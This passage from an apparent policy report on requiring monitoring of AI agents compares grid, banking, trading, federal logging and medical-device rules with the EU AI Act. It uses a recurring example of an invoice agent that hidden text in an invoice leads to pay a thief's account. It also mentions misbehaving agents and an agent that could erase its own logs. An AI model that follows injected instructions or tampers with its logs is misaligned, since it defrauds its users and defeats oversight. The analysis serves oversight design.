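"Anomalous" here broadly means unexpected, undesired, unusual or undetermined. A utility can find such traffic by using software that learns what is normal and flags departures from it, or by searching for the known signatures of earlier attacks. FERC had asked for baselines in Order 887, but the standard mentions a baseline only as one example of the evidence a utility might show an auditor. FERC accepted this as meeting its objective.

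An alert may lead to an incident response, further investigation, a software adjustment or no action. NERC designed the standard around detection, and the standard doesn't require a utility to block anything.

### Why the drafters left so much to each utility

NERC (2024) told utilities during the consultation that its drafters never intended them to monitor every connection. This was partly because the drafters concluded that they could not write detailed collection rules to fit every network and technology already in use. They also expected that collecting more data would sometimes make detection worse, because the same message can pass through several switches and appear several times in the data, and heavy traffic can overwhelm the analysis software. On some small networks, a utility would have to insert a new device to monitor traffic, and if that device failed, it could disable part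 of the control system.

The drafters openly accepted that utilities would not see all of their network traffic. In their example, some traffic between secondary devices never reaches the core switch, and the utility doesn't collect it. They also wrote that a utility may suppress alerts during maintenance or a storm, and that short losses of visibility should not count as violations.

A rule for AI agents that pairs a short binding duty with a long non-binding explanation can outlast the products on sale when it was written. Its drafters don't need to know in 2026 what the best monitor will look like in 2030. This partly addresses the worry that a statute would lock in today's methods.

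But the utility decides where to monitor, what counts as abnormal, how long to keep the data and how to respond to an alert. The standard sets no minimum share of intrusions that a monitor must detect, no limit on false alarms and no deadline for reviewing alerts. A utility could build an excellent system under these terms, but it could also comply by buying a product, leaving it on its default settings and documenting its reasons.

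R2 requires a utility to retain data only on activity it has judged anomalous, so the utility is allowed to delete the record of any attack that its monitor missed. This weakness would matter even more for agents. Under a rule modeled on R2, Anthropic could lawfully have deleted the old transcripts in which it found its January 2026 incident.

### Objections and replies

Almost everyone who commented on the 2022 proposal agreed that internal monitoring was useful. They fought over how far the duty should reach.

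ITC, a transmission company, wanted to confine the monitoring rule to control centers. It had divided its network into many small protected zones with few connections in each, and argued that monitoring their "fixed, small-scale network traffic" would cost far more than it was worth. It preferred to let only approved programs run on each machine. FERC replied that approving programs is a different protection from monitoring traffic, that small zones need monitoring too, and that ITC had not explained why the benefit would be small. FERC's argument was stronger, because an intruder's messages should be unusually easy to spot when traffic is fixed and small.

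Idaho Power had more success arguing that the rule could create a new way in for attackers. Some medium-impact sites had no outside connection, and a utility might add one just to send monitoring data to its analysts. FERC dropped those sites from the order, citing this kind of concern along with the strain on staff and budgets. High-impact systems stayed in, whether or not they had outside connections.

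FERC also left out low-impact systems. Utilities don't have to list these systems individually or draw a perimeter around them, and FERC concluded that a monitoring duty would be hard to carry out and audit. It asked NERC for a study instead.

There was more disagreement over access-control systems. APPA (2024), which represents publicly owned utilities, supported CIP-015-1 but opposed extending it to these systems. It and four other trade associations warned that utilities lacked the money, equipment and staff, and that extra tools would produce so many false alarms that analysts would stop paying attention. They asked for a feasibility study first, and wanted access-control systems that only monitor to be treated as less risky than those that let people in.

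FERC refused the study because it considered the threat well established. It noted that two of the three incidents in NERC's latest annual report were attempts on access-control systems outside the perimeter. Three incidents are not many, but FERC also cited intelligence reports of attackers using such systems to move toward the grid's controls. It also rejected the distinction between systems that monitor and systems that admit people, because an attacker who takes over a monitoring system can see the information needed to get past the security controls. A monitor that reads every trace of a company's agents would create the same risk, so it would need at least as much protection as the agents.

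FERC's answer on false alarms was weaker. It told utilities they could set thresholds and baselines so that only traffic with signs of malicious intent would raise an alert. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but usually means missing more attacks, and FERC did not say how many missed attacks it would tolerate.

### What it costs

FERC estimated that 400 of the 1,636 US entities subject to its cybersecurity standards would have new paperwork under CIP-015-1. Each would spend 340 hours a year on it for the first three years, at an annual cost of about $29,000, or $11.6 million for all 400. (FERC's table gives a total of $32,116 per entity, which doesn't match the table's rows.)

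These figures cover only the cost of documents, such as the written rationale for choosing data feeds and the description of how the utility protects its data. They leave out sensors, software and the analysts who read the alerts, which are surely the larger expense, so they don't show that monitoring AI agents would be cheap. FERC said it believed the extension's benefits would outweigh its costs, and criticized the trade associations for offering no evidence that it would be wasteful, but it gave no estimate of the full cost.

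### Audits and fines

NERC and the regional bodies that work under it periodically audit utilities, relying on documents that each utility keeps to demonstrate compliance. CIP-015-1 requires utilities to keep these documents for three years. Utilities do not send in their monitoring results.

NERC grades violations by severity. Failing to implement one of R1's three parts, such as detection, is a "High" violation, and leaving out all of them is "Severe". R1's two lower grades are empty, so no grade covers a utility that has a detection method and documents it properly but runs it badly. Missing an attack is not in itself a violation either. That is fair to a utility that did its best against a skilled intruder, but it means an audit reveals little about whether the monitoring works.

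Federal law allows fines of more than $1 million per violation per day. No one has yet paid a fine under CIP-015-1, since the first deadline is in 2028, but NERC has penalized breaches of its older cybersecurity standards. In January 2019 it filed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations, citing their long duration and repeated failures to put protections in place. NERC withheld the company's name for security reasons, so customers and investors could not learn from NERC that the company had committed the violations. News outlets identified it as Duke Energy, which had revenue of about $24 billion a year. A penalty of that size probably gets a compliance department's attention, but it would hardly change the company's finances.

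### How far the analogy holds for agents

CIP-015-1 relies on several features that could mostly be taken for granted in grid networks. A rule for AI agents can borrow its structure only where agents share those features.

A protected grid network has a border, and its traffic passes through switches that the utility owns, so there is usually somewhere to attach a sensor. The invoice agent has no such border. It works through a cloud host, the supplier's portal and the bank, using ordinary accounts and encrypted connections. A sensor on the furniture maker's network would record that a computer in accounts had contacted the bank, as it does every week. NERC lists encrypted traffic as a weakness of network monitoring on the grid, and most traffic from agents that use outside services would be encrypted.

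A deployer can avoid much of this problem by collecting data from the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. That software handles each payment order in readable form before it leaves, so it can serve the same purpose as the core switch. The data is less complete for an agent that writes and runs its own code, because a single tool call can start a program that then takes hundreds of actions. This approach is also less useful when the agent is a hosted product and the deployer can't see that software.

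Ordinary network monitoring still catches some agents, as the Tor alert at the UK AI Security Institute showed. But it would not flag an agent that pays the wrong account through the expected bank.

Utilities also know what they have to monitor, at least for the systems that CIP-015-1 covers. Many companies don't know which agents they have, because an employee can connect one to a mailbox or a customer database with their own login. Such agents resemble the low-impact systems that FERC left out because nobody had listed them or defined a boundary around them. By FERC's reasoning, a company needs an inventory of its agents before a duty to monitor them is of much use.

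The biggest difference is that normal behavior is harder to define for an AI agent than for a substation. Machines in a substation exchange much the same messages day after day, so software can learn the pattern. Even there, NERC expects many false alarms until a utility has tuned its system, and more during maintenance or bad weather. An agent's steps vary from run to run, and its behavior may change when the provider updates the model. If a monitor flagged every unfamiliar sequence of steps, staff at the furniture maker would soon ignore its alerts.

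The results of an agent's work can be far more regular than the steps it takes. The invoice agent should pay known suppliers, for amounts that match orders, into accounts that seldom change. A payment to a new bank account is rare whatever steps lead to it, and a clerk could check each case by phone. Checking results against a baseline works much less well for a general assistant that books travel and rewrites databases than for an agent with one narrow job, since nobody can say in advance what the assistant's normal results are. A drafter could reasonably expect baselines for narrow agents but would need some other method for general assistants.

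R3 would apply to AI agents with little change. NERC suggests keeping monitoring data on a separate network with its own logins, so that an intruder who controls the monitored machines cannot erase the evidence. An agent with write access to its own log could also erase evidence, so the log should be stored where the agent's account cannot reach it.

Speed is a harder problem. FERC expects monitoring to help because intruders usually spend a long time, sometimes months, exploring a network, collecting passwords and moving from machine to machine. An alert in the first week can let operators stop them before they touch a circuit breaker. Some misbehaving agents are slow too, as Mythos 5 was, but the invoice agent can change a bank account and send the money within a minute. The passive monitoring that CIP-015-1 permits would record the theft without preventing it, so payments would still need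 a check before they are sent.

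## Learning from banks, trading firms, government agencies and medical devices

The grid rule's first deadline isn't until 2028, so evidence on how monitoring duties work in practice has to come from older rules. US banks have had to monitor their customers' transactions for decades. Stockbrokers have had to apply automatic limits to orders since 2011, and federal agencies have had to keep detailed security logs since 2021. Many makers of medical devices need permission before they can sell them, and all must report serious harm afterwards.

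### What banks must report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is the basis of US rules against money laundering. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers it. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programs, and in 2001 it made the programs mandatory, according to a proposal to reform the rules (FinCEN, 2026). A bank must have internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing.

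A bank must also file suspicious activity reports. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which settled a case against TD Bank, says a bank must report transactions totaling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction makes no sense for that customer and has no reasonable explanation. The bank generally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts that call for a report. Filing doesn't oblige it to close the account.

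Banks find these transactions with software that applies rules called scenarios. A scenario might flag a customer who makes several cash deposits of just under $10,000. Investigators then review each alert and decide whether to file a report.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year from banks, casinos and other filers, up from 4.3 million in 2022. The same filers also sent 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which they must file even when nothing looks wrong.

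*Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, reports that 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017. They filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept count, a median of 4% of those reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19 banks, about 1 alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work and related duties.

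### How much investigators use the reports

The institute has an interest in making the rules look wasteful, and its 4% figure leaves out investigators who find a report in FinCEN's database and never contact the bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Agencies probably access a larger share of suspicious activity reports, because most cash reports describe lawful business.

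Part of the excess comes from the $10,000 reporting threshold, which has not been updated since the Treasury set it in 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of cash reports filed each year by at least 90%. A rule on AI agents that fixed a sum of money or a number of steps in its text would become outdated in the same way.

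The reports look much more useful when counted by investigation. FinCEN says that the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched the data in 94% of its cases in 2025, and that 88.6% of the cases it opened involved a main subject named in at least one report. But with more than 20 million cash reports a year, many suspects would appear in the database by chance. The share of investigations that began with a report, 11.7%, is more telling. Nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report, so roughly one IRS criminal investigation in ten started because a bank or another filer noticed something suspicious.

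The government doesn't keep the data needed to judge whether this justifies the cost. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no comprehensive figures on the outcomes of money laundering investigations across agencies. FinCEN had surveyed the agencies that use its data, but only 2% to 10% responded. GAO recommended that the Justice Department lead an effort to produce government-wide figures. The office that was building the database closed in 2025, and the recommendation remains open.

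Banks also learn little about whether their reports help. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) reported that law enforcement agencies usually don't track which reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell the banks. Without that feedback, a bank has no good way to improve the scenarios it uses to flag transactions.

### Why banks report too much

A bank may have to pay a large fine if it misses a money launderer, but if it files a pointless report, it pays only for the time spent writing it. It is therefore safer for the bank to file when in doubt, a habit known as defensive filing. If a bank reported every transaction, investigators could not tell from its reports which customers deserve attention.

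Brookings' *What the FinCEN leaks reveal about the ongoing war on dirty money* notes that banks' suspicious activity reports had quadrupled since 2003, to about 4,000 a year for each FinCEN employee. It also cites a study of the late 2000s by the economists Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden. In that period, Dutch banks filed fewer reports and US banks filed far more, but convictions for offenses related to money laundering rose in the Netherlands and stayed fairly flat in the US.

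This is weak evidence that fewer reports lead to more convictions, since the two countries differ in many other ways. The figure of 4,000 reports per FinCEN employee also overstates the problem, because investigators at hundreds of agencies search the reports by name. A report that nobody reads this year may still be useful later if its subject becomes a suspect. But an archive helps solve crimes after they happen. If a regulator wanted AI companies to warn it of dangerous agents in time to act, a flood of defensive reports would do more harm than it does in banking.

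### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, had a monitoring program with all the required parts: a responsible officer, software, investigators and an internal audit team. But in October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate program.

*TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a Justice Department announcement posted by the IRS, says that the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. Its monitoring software skipped most check transactions and all domestic transfers through the automated network that carries payroll and bill payments. The bank added no new rules for flagging suspicious transactions from at least 2014 until late 2022, though it introduced new services in that time, such as the payment app Zelle.

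Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. One deposited large amounts of cash and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep the deposits going. In another scheme, five employees helped launderers by issuing dozens of ATM cards for withdrawals in Colombia.

The bank also struggled with the activity it did monitor. FinCEN found a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. Managers held spending on the program flat while the bank grew, and two of them listed this as an accomplishment in their self-assessments. When a senior executive called staffing "really concerning," the global head of the program replied in part by suggesting less rigorous reviews.

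Even a correct decision could have little effect if the bank was slow to act on it. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts the bank's own staff had asked to close received more than $5 billion while closure was pending. Until about the summer of 2019, a single employee reviewed all requests to close retail accounts.

TD Bank's regulators and internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about these problems, and FinCEN had already fined the bank in 2013 for failing to report a Ponzi scheme. An auditor could have exposed the failure years earlier by asking what share of transactions the bank's monitoring system screened, rather than just whether it had one. Under a rule for AI agents, an organization could likewise show an inspector that it had installed a monitor while connecting it to only 8% of its agents' actions.

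TD Bank agreed to pay the Justice Department a fine of $1.43 billion and to forfeit $452 million. FinCEN imposed a separate penalty of $1.3 billion and said that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, and that thousands of these failures were willful. Two other regulators also imposed penalties, but these counted toward the larger amounts (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The total was roughly $3 billion, more than the $2.3 billion that the US bank earned in 2023. That is a far stronger deterrent than the $10 million penalty in the Duke Energy case, but it came about a decade after the problems began.

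### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since tried to cut the paperwork. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking agencies told banks that a transaction near $10,000 isn't suspicious merely because of its size. They also said that a bank needn't separately review a customer after filing a report, or document a decision not to file. Without changing the law, the agencies corrected habits that banks had developed out of caution, including one that grew from a suggestion FinCEN made in 2000.

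A larger change is still pending. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed to judge programs by their effectiveness rather than by technical compliance, and to let banks move resources from lower-risk customers to higher-risk ones. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly established a program, regulators could bring certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in running it. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN has continued to impose penalties. In August it fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its second penalty against the firm.

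The reforms address over-reporting sensibly, but they weaken oversight somewhat. If banks stop recording why they dismissed an alert, an auditor will find it harder to tell a good decision from a careless one. Anyone testing a monitor for AI agents would need the same record of reasons. Judging effectiveness also requires evidence of what works, and GAO found that the government mostly lacks it.

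Banks can be slow to report because their reports are mainly meant to help investigators later. Speed matters much more to the victim of a theft. FinCEN runs a program that asks foreign authorities to freeze stolen money. It says that in fiscal year 2025 victims reported $362.6 million stolen, partners froze half of it, and victims got back $95.5 million, or about 26% of the total reported. Half of the frozen money came from cases of business email compromise, in which a thief tricks a company into paying the wrong account. The furniture maker lost its money in much the same way, and after five weeks its chances of recovering it would have been worse.

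### Trading firms and the 45 minutes at Knight Capital

Stock trading leaves even less time. Before 2010, some brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. A broker must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these limits itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

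Knight Capital was one of the largest US stock traders when the rule took effect. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, in late July 2012 a technician installed new trading software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that turned on the old code. That code sent out small orders to fill a larger one, but it no longer detected when the larger order was complete, so it kept sending them.

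Trading opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1. Over the next 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with billions of dollars in shares it didn't want and lost more than $460 million. Within days it needed a $400 million rescue, and in 2013 it merged with a competitor.

Knight was already monitoring its systems. They sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Employees could also see the firm's positions on a monitoring screen. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. When staff responded, they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which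 activated the old code there too.

A better monitoring screen might have saved Knight several minutes, but an automatic limit on the account would have stopped the trading almost at once, without anyone having to understand the fault. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Regulators have since built the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of stock orders, but it helps them reconstruct such events rather than stop them.

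Limits work only if someone sets them properly. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over controls that were too loose to prevent at least 15 market disruptions. Merrill had set a limit of 5 million shares per order for one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day.

A later case at Citigroup in London, under similar British rules, shows the difference between a block and a warning. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of it. For the rest, the system displayed 711 warnings in a pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader dismissed it. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

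The furniture maker's agent has a limit too, since the clerk told it to pay only invoices under €20,000. But that limit is only text that the model reads, and other text can lead the model to ignore it. Under a rule like the SEC's, the payment software would enforce the limit, and the agent couldn't change it. That would have capped the loss on each payment, though it wouldn't have prevented the theft of a €14,200 payment. A daily cap or a hold on newly changed bank accounts would have reduced the losses further.

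### Federal agencies and their security logs

After the SolarWinds attack, investigators found that many federal agencies lacked the logs to establish what the intruders had done. In August 2021 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31, which set out what agencies had to log. They had to keep most logs ready to search for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18 months. Agencies had one year to reach the basic level of logging maturity, 18 months to reach the intermediate level and two years to reach the advanced level, which included automated responses and analysis of users' behavior.

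GAO checked 23 large agencies when the last deadline arrived in August 2023. Three had reached the advanced level and three the basic level. The other 17 were still at level zero, which the memorandum describes as not effective. Agencies told GAO that they lacked skilled staff, found the logging technically difficult and received too little information about threats.

These agencies had security teams and direct orders from the White House, yet 17 of 23 couldn't meet the basic level within two years. A furniture maker is unlikely to manage something comparable without a product that automates most of it. The levels were still a good idea, because they let GAO report how far each agency had come instead of only that 20 had failed. The deadlines left too little time for hiring, and the long list of logs gave agencies little help in deciding where to start. The cybersecurity agency CISA later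 published guidance on which logs to collect first.

Good logs can help detect problems quickly when someone has decided what to look for. In June 2023 the State Department discovered that hackers linked to China were reading its email, which Microsoft hosted. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the case, credited the discovery to an alert that the department's own staff had written. The alert relied on records of who had opened which messages, and Microsoft supplied those records only to customers who paid for a premium service. The hackers had entered 22 organizations, most of which couldn't have seen the intrusion in their own logs. Under government pressure, Microsoft agreed to provide more logs at no extra charge.

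Deployers of AI agents depend on their suppliers in the same way, and many agent products give users little or no way to monitor usage. If the duty fell only on deployers, customers of those products would have to keep records they can't get.

### Medical devices, approved before sale and watched afterwards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices both before and after sale, which makes them the best available test of whether one stage of regulation can replace the other. Before sale, the maker of a high-risk device such as a heart valve must usually submit clinical evidence that it is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker need only show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. After sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions within 30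 days. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but individual doctors don't have to.

Reporting of device problems has been poor from the start. GAO estimated in 1986 that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and Congress responded in 1990 by extending the reporting duty to hospitals. The FDA now receives more than two million reports a year. It still warns that they can't be used to work out how often a device fails, because many problems go unreported and nobody knows how many times each device was used. Many reports also come late. Everhart and colleagues (2025, *BMJ*) found that about 71% of manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022 arrived within the 30-day limit.

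The power morcellator shows how such a system can fail. Surgeons used this instrument to cut up growths in the uterus so they could remove them through a small incision. If a growth contained an undetected cancer, the instrument could spread it through the abdomen. The FDA cleared the first model in 1991. GAO found in 2017 that the agency received no reports of spreading cancer until December 2013, 22 years later. The FDA then estimated that about 1 in 350 women who had surgery for these growths had a hidden cancer of this kind. A surgeon who saw a cancer return months later might not connect it to the instrument, so there was often no obvious malfunction to report.

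Surveillance worked better for the ASR hip, a metal-surfaced artificial joint made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. The FDA cleared one version in 2005 through the easier route. Patients soon began to need second operations because the metal surfaces wore and shed debris. Registries in Australia and the UK record nearly every hip replacement and repeat operation, so they could compare the ASR with other hips. The UK registry found that about 13% of the total hip version needed replacing within five years. DePuy recalled the product in 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one.

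Because the registries counted successful operations as well as failures, they succeeded where ordinary reports had not. This is the most encouraging part of the comparison for AI agents, because software can record every task automatically, without relying on busy staff to notice harm and fill in a form. But a log would help little with a problem like the morcellator's, where the harm appears much later and somewhere else.

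Even good surveillance revealed the hip's defect only after tens of thousands of operations. Stricter approval might have prevented some of them. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in a *BMJ* study of new devices sold in Europe, where approval at the time required less evidence of effectiveness than in the US. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. Companies may have taken their riskier products to Europe first, which would explain part of the gap. The result is still evidence against the idea that monitoring a product in use makes up for weak checks before sale.

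A faulty AI agent is easier to withdraw than a faulty hip implant, because a provider can switch off a hosted model in minutes, while replacing an implant requires surgery. Discovering a fault late is therefore less harmful for many agents, which strengthens the case for relying on monitoring. Quick withdrawal doesn't help when the harm is irreversible, and it isn't possible when the developer has published the model's weights.

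### Conditions to check a rule against

Where these mandates worked, they did so under particular conditions. A drafter can check a proposed rule on AI agents for each of those conditions.

| Condition | Evidence | What a rule on agents should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone measures coverage against all activity | Hip registries counted every operation, while TD Bank left 92% of its volume unmonitored | A count of agents and actions, and the share that the monitor reads |
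| Automatic blocks stop fast harm | Citigroup's blocks stopped $255 billion, while Knight's staff took 45 minutes | Limits on irreversible actions, enforced outside the agent |
| Limits fit normal activity | Merrill allowed orders over 60 times a stock's daily volume | Limits based on each agent's usual work, with regular review |
| Organizations can get the data | The State Department had to pay extra for the logs that exposed its intruders | A duty on providers to supply usable logs |
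| Trained people handle the alerts | TD Bank had 70,000 alerts waiting, and federal agencies lacked skilled staff | A limit on how long alerts may wait |
| Reports lead to feedback | Banks rarely learn which of their reports helped | A duty on the authority to tell organizations what was useful |
| Checks before release remain | Devices that Europe approved first had more alerts and recalls | Testing for harms that monitoring would find too late |

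Some of these conditions conflict. If TD Bank had extended its software to the other 92% of its transactions in 2018 without hiring anyone, the backlog would have grown far beyond 70,000 alerts. A rule that requires full coverage therefore has to account for the staff needed to read the results, or let organizations cover low-risk agents with automatic limits and have people review the rest. Banks are only now getting permission to make that kind of choice, more than fifty years after Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act.

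## Deciding who must monitor which agents

The rule must first specify which agents it covers and which organization must monitor each one. Otherwise, an inspector can't work out what share of agents is monitored. A similar check would have exposed the gaps in TD Bank's transaction monitoring.

The duty to monitor could fall on providers, deployers, cloud hosts or operators of critical infrastructure such as electricity, water and health care. The grid standard CIP-015-1 is a rule for critical infrastructure. Most newer texts on AI agents put the duty on providers, deployers or both.

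### What each party can stop, and who would pay

The four differ in what they can stop as much as in what they can see.

| Party | What it can stop | What is out of its reach | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model's next response, a customer's account, or the model for everyone | Copies of published weights, and actions already under way | A few large companies and many smaller vendors, which can spread the cost over their customers |
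| Cloud host | The computers or model service it rents out | Agents that run elsewhere | A few large companies |
| Deployer | Tool calls that pass through its own software, and the agent's logins | The inner steps of a hosted product | Every organization that uses agents, however small |
| Operator of critical infrastructure | The same as any deployer, plus the agent's connection to physical equipment | Agents outside its own systems | Hundreds or thousands of organizations, many with security staff |

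A provider can stop a customer's agent but often can't block only the harmful action. If the invoice agent's provider noticed the hidden instruction, it could refuse to continue the task or suspend the furniture maker's account, which would also stop the legitimate payments. It couldn't hold back only the payments to newly changed bank accounts, because that setting is in the furniture maker's payment software. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a provider can train a model to behave more safely but doesn't choose the tools, logins or checks in a customer's system. Both work for JFrog, which sells software to those customers and has an interest in having them do the monitoring, but they are right about who makes these choices. The furniture maker, for example, decided that one agent could both edit bank details and send money.

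Serving many customers gives a provider an advantage that no deployer can match. If a thief sends invoices containing the same white text to 50 companies, each company receives one slightly odd invoice, but the provider receives that text 50 times.

Cost is another reason to have the provider do the monitoring. The cost of running a monitor grows with the agent's activity, so it is similar whoever pays. But even an organization with a single agent also needs someone who can read the alerts. A provider can share a team of analysts among thousands of customers, whereas a ten-person firm that hired one analyst would increase its staff by 10%.

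A sensible default is to make the deployer responsible for monitoring and let it pay the provider or a specialist to do the work. The provider should have to supply usable records and look for attacks that hit many customers at once. A general duty on cloud hosts to monitor agents would add less, since a host would have to read its customers' traffic without knowing what they had asked their agents to do. However these duties are divided, the rule should name one responsible organization for each agent, or the provider and the deployer may each assume that the other is monitoring it.

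### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act splits logging and monitoring duties between providers and deployers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
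| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it sees a serious risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyze data on how the system performs after sale, following a written plan |

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged and changed one paragraph of Article 72, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026, but it now has until September 2, 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template.

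Article 26 comes closest to runtime monitoring, but it doesn't say how often a deployer must check the system or how much of its activity to review. It also ties the deployer's duty to the provider's instructions, so the duty is vague if the instructions are. Article 72 has a different purpose. It covers post-market monitoring, which the Act defines as collecting and reviewing experience to find out whether a system needs correcting (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy). This resembles the surveillance of medical devices. It could show a provider that its agents are often misled by hidden text, but it wouldn't necessarily catch any particular theft.

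The words "under its control" leave a gap in Articles 19 and 26. If a cloud host holds the logs and neither the provider nor the deployer has arranged access, both could argue that they had no logs to keep.

None of the four articles applies yet. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments, which had made compliance harder than expected.

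A system already on the market on its compliance date is exempt from most of these duties until its design changes significantly. An agent may not stay exempt for long if a new underlying model counts as a significant design change, which someone would have to decide.

### Agents outside the high-risk class

The AI Act classes an agent as high-risk in only two cases. The first is when the agent is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an outside assessor. The second is when its provider intends it for a use on the Act's list, which includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

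| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays suppliers' invoices | No | Not on the list |
| Writes code and installs it on live systems | No | Not on the list |
| Answers email, books travel and edits files | No | Not on the list |
| Looks for card fraud | No | The credit entry excludes fraud detection |
| Looks for intruders in a power company's network | No | The recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity |
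| Converts job applications to a standard format | Usually not | The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, unless the system profiles people |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes, from December 2027 | Employment is on the list |
| Keeps pressure in a gas network within safe limits | Yes, from December 2027 | It is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Interprets scans as part of a medical device that needs outside approval | Yes, from August 2028 | It belongs to a regulated product |

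The Act excludes some agents altogether, including those used only for military, defense or national security purposes and those built and used only for scientific research. People who run an agent for purely personal use have no deployer's duties. The Act leaves logging and monitoring of AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft to the laws on those products.

The 2026 amendments also narrowed the meaning of a safety component. An AI system used only for convenience, automation or service efficiency, with no safety function, no longer qualifies, so an agent that schedules a water company's maintenance crews is probably outside the class. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, so a provider should not be able to avoid the classification by calling its product a convenience.

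General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their category under the Act depends on the purpose their provider intended. If the furniture maker buys an office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants, it legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The company that built the assistant would normally have to supply documentation, warn of known failures and give technical access. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence to that effect in the terms of sale could therefore leave the furniture maker with duties it has no practical way to carry out.

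The Act doesn't require anyone to keep or review logs for an agent outside the class. The agent's deployer must support its staff in learning about AI but, under the 2026 amendments, needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

This leaves out much of the most consequential work that agents do. Kainan and Hershman cite a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generated 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall. The class includes an agent that ranks applicants for a single job but not one that can change the code behind a service with a billion users.

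The EU's list of purposes made sense for systems that judge people, since the harm comes from an unfair or mistaken decision. An agent's potential for harm depends more on its permissions. Companies can apply a list of purposes in advance, however, whereas permissions may change at any time. A monitoring rule could keep most of that certainty by listing a few powers, such as moving money, changing who has access to a system, deleting records, sending confidential data outside the organization, running code on live systems or controlling physical equipment. An agent would come under the rule when its deployer gave it one of those powers. The people who grant permissions could check the list as they did so.

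### Singapore and the financial supervisors

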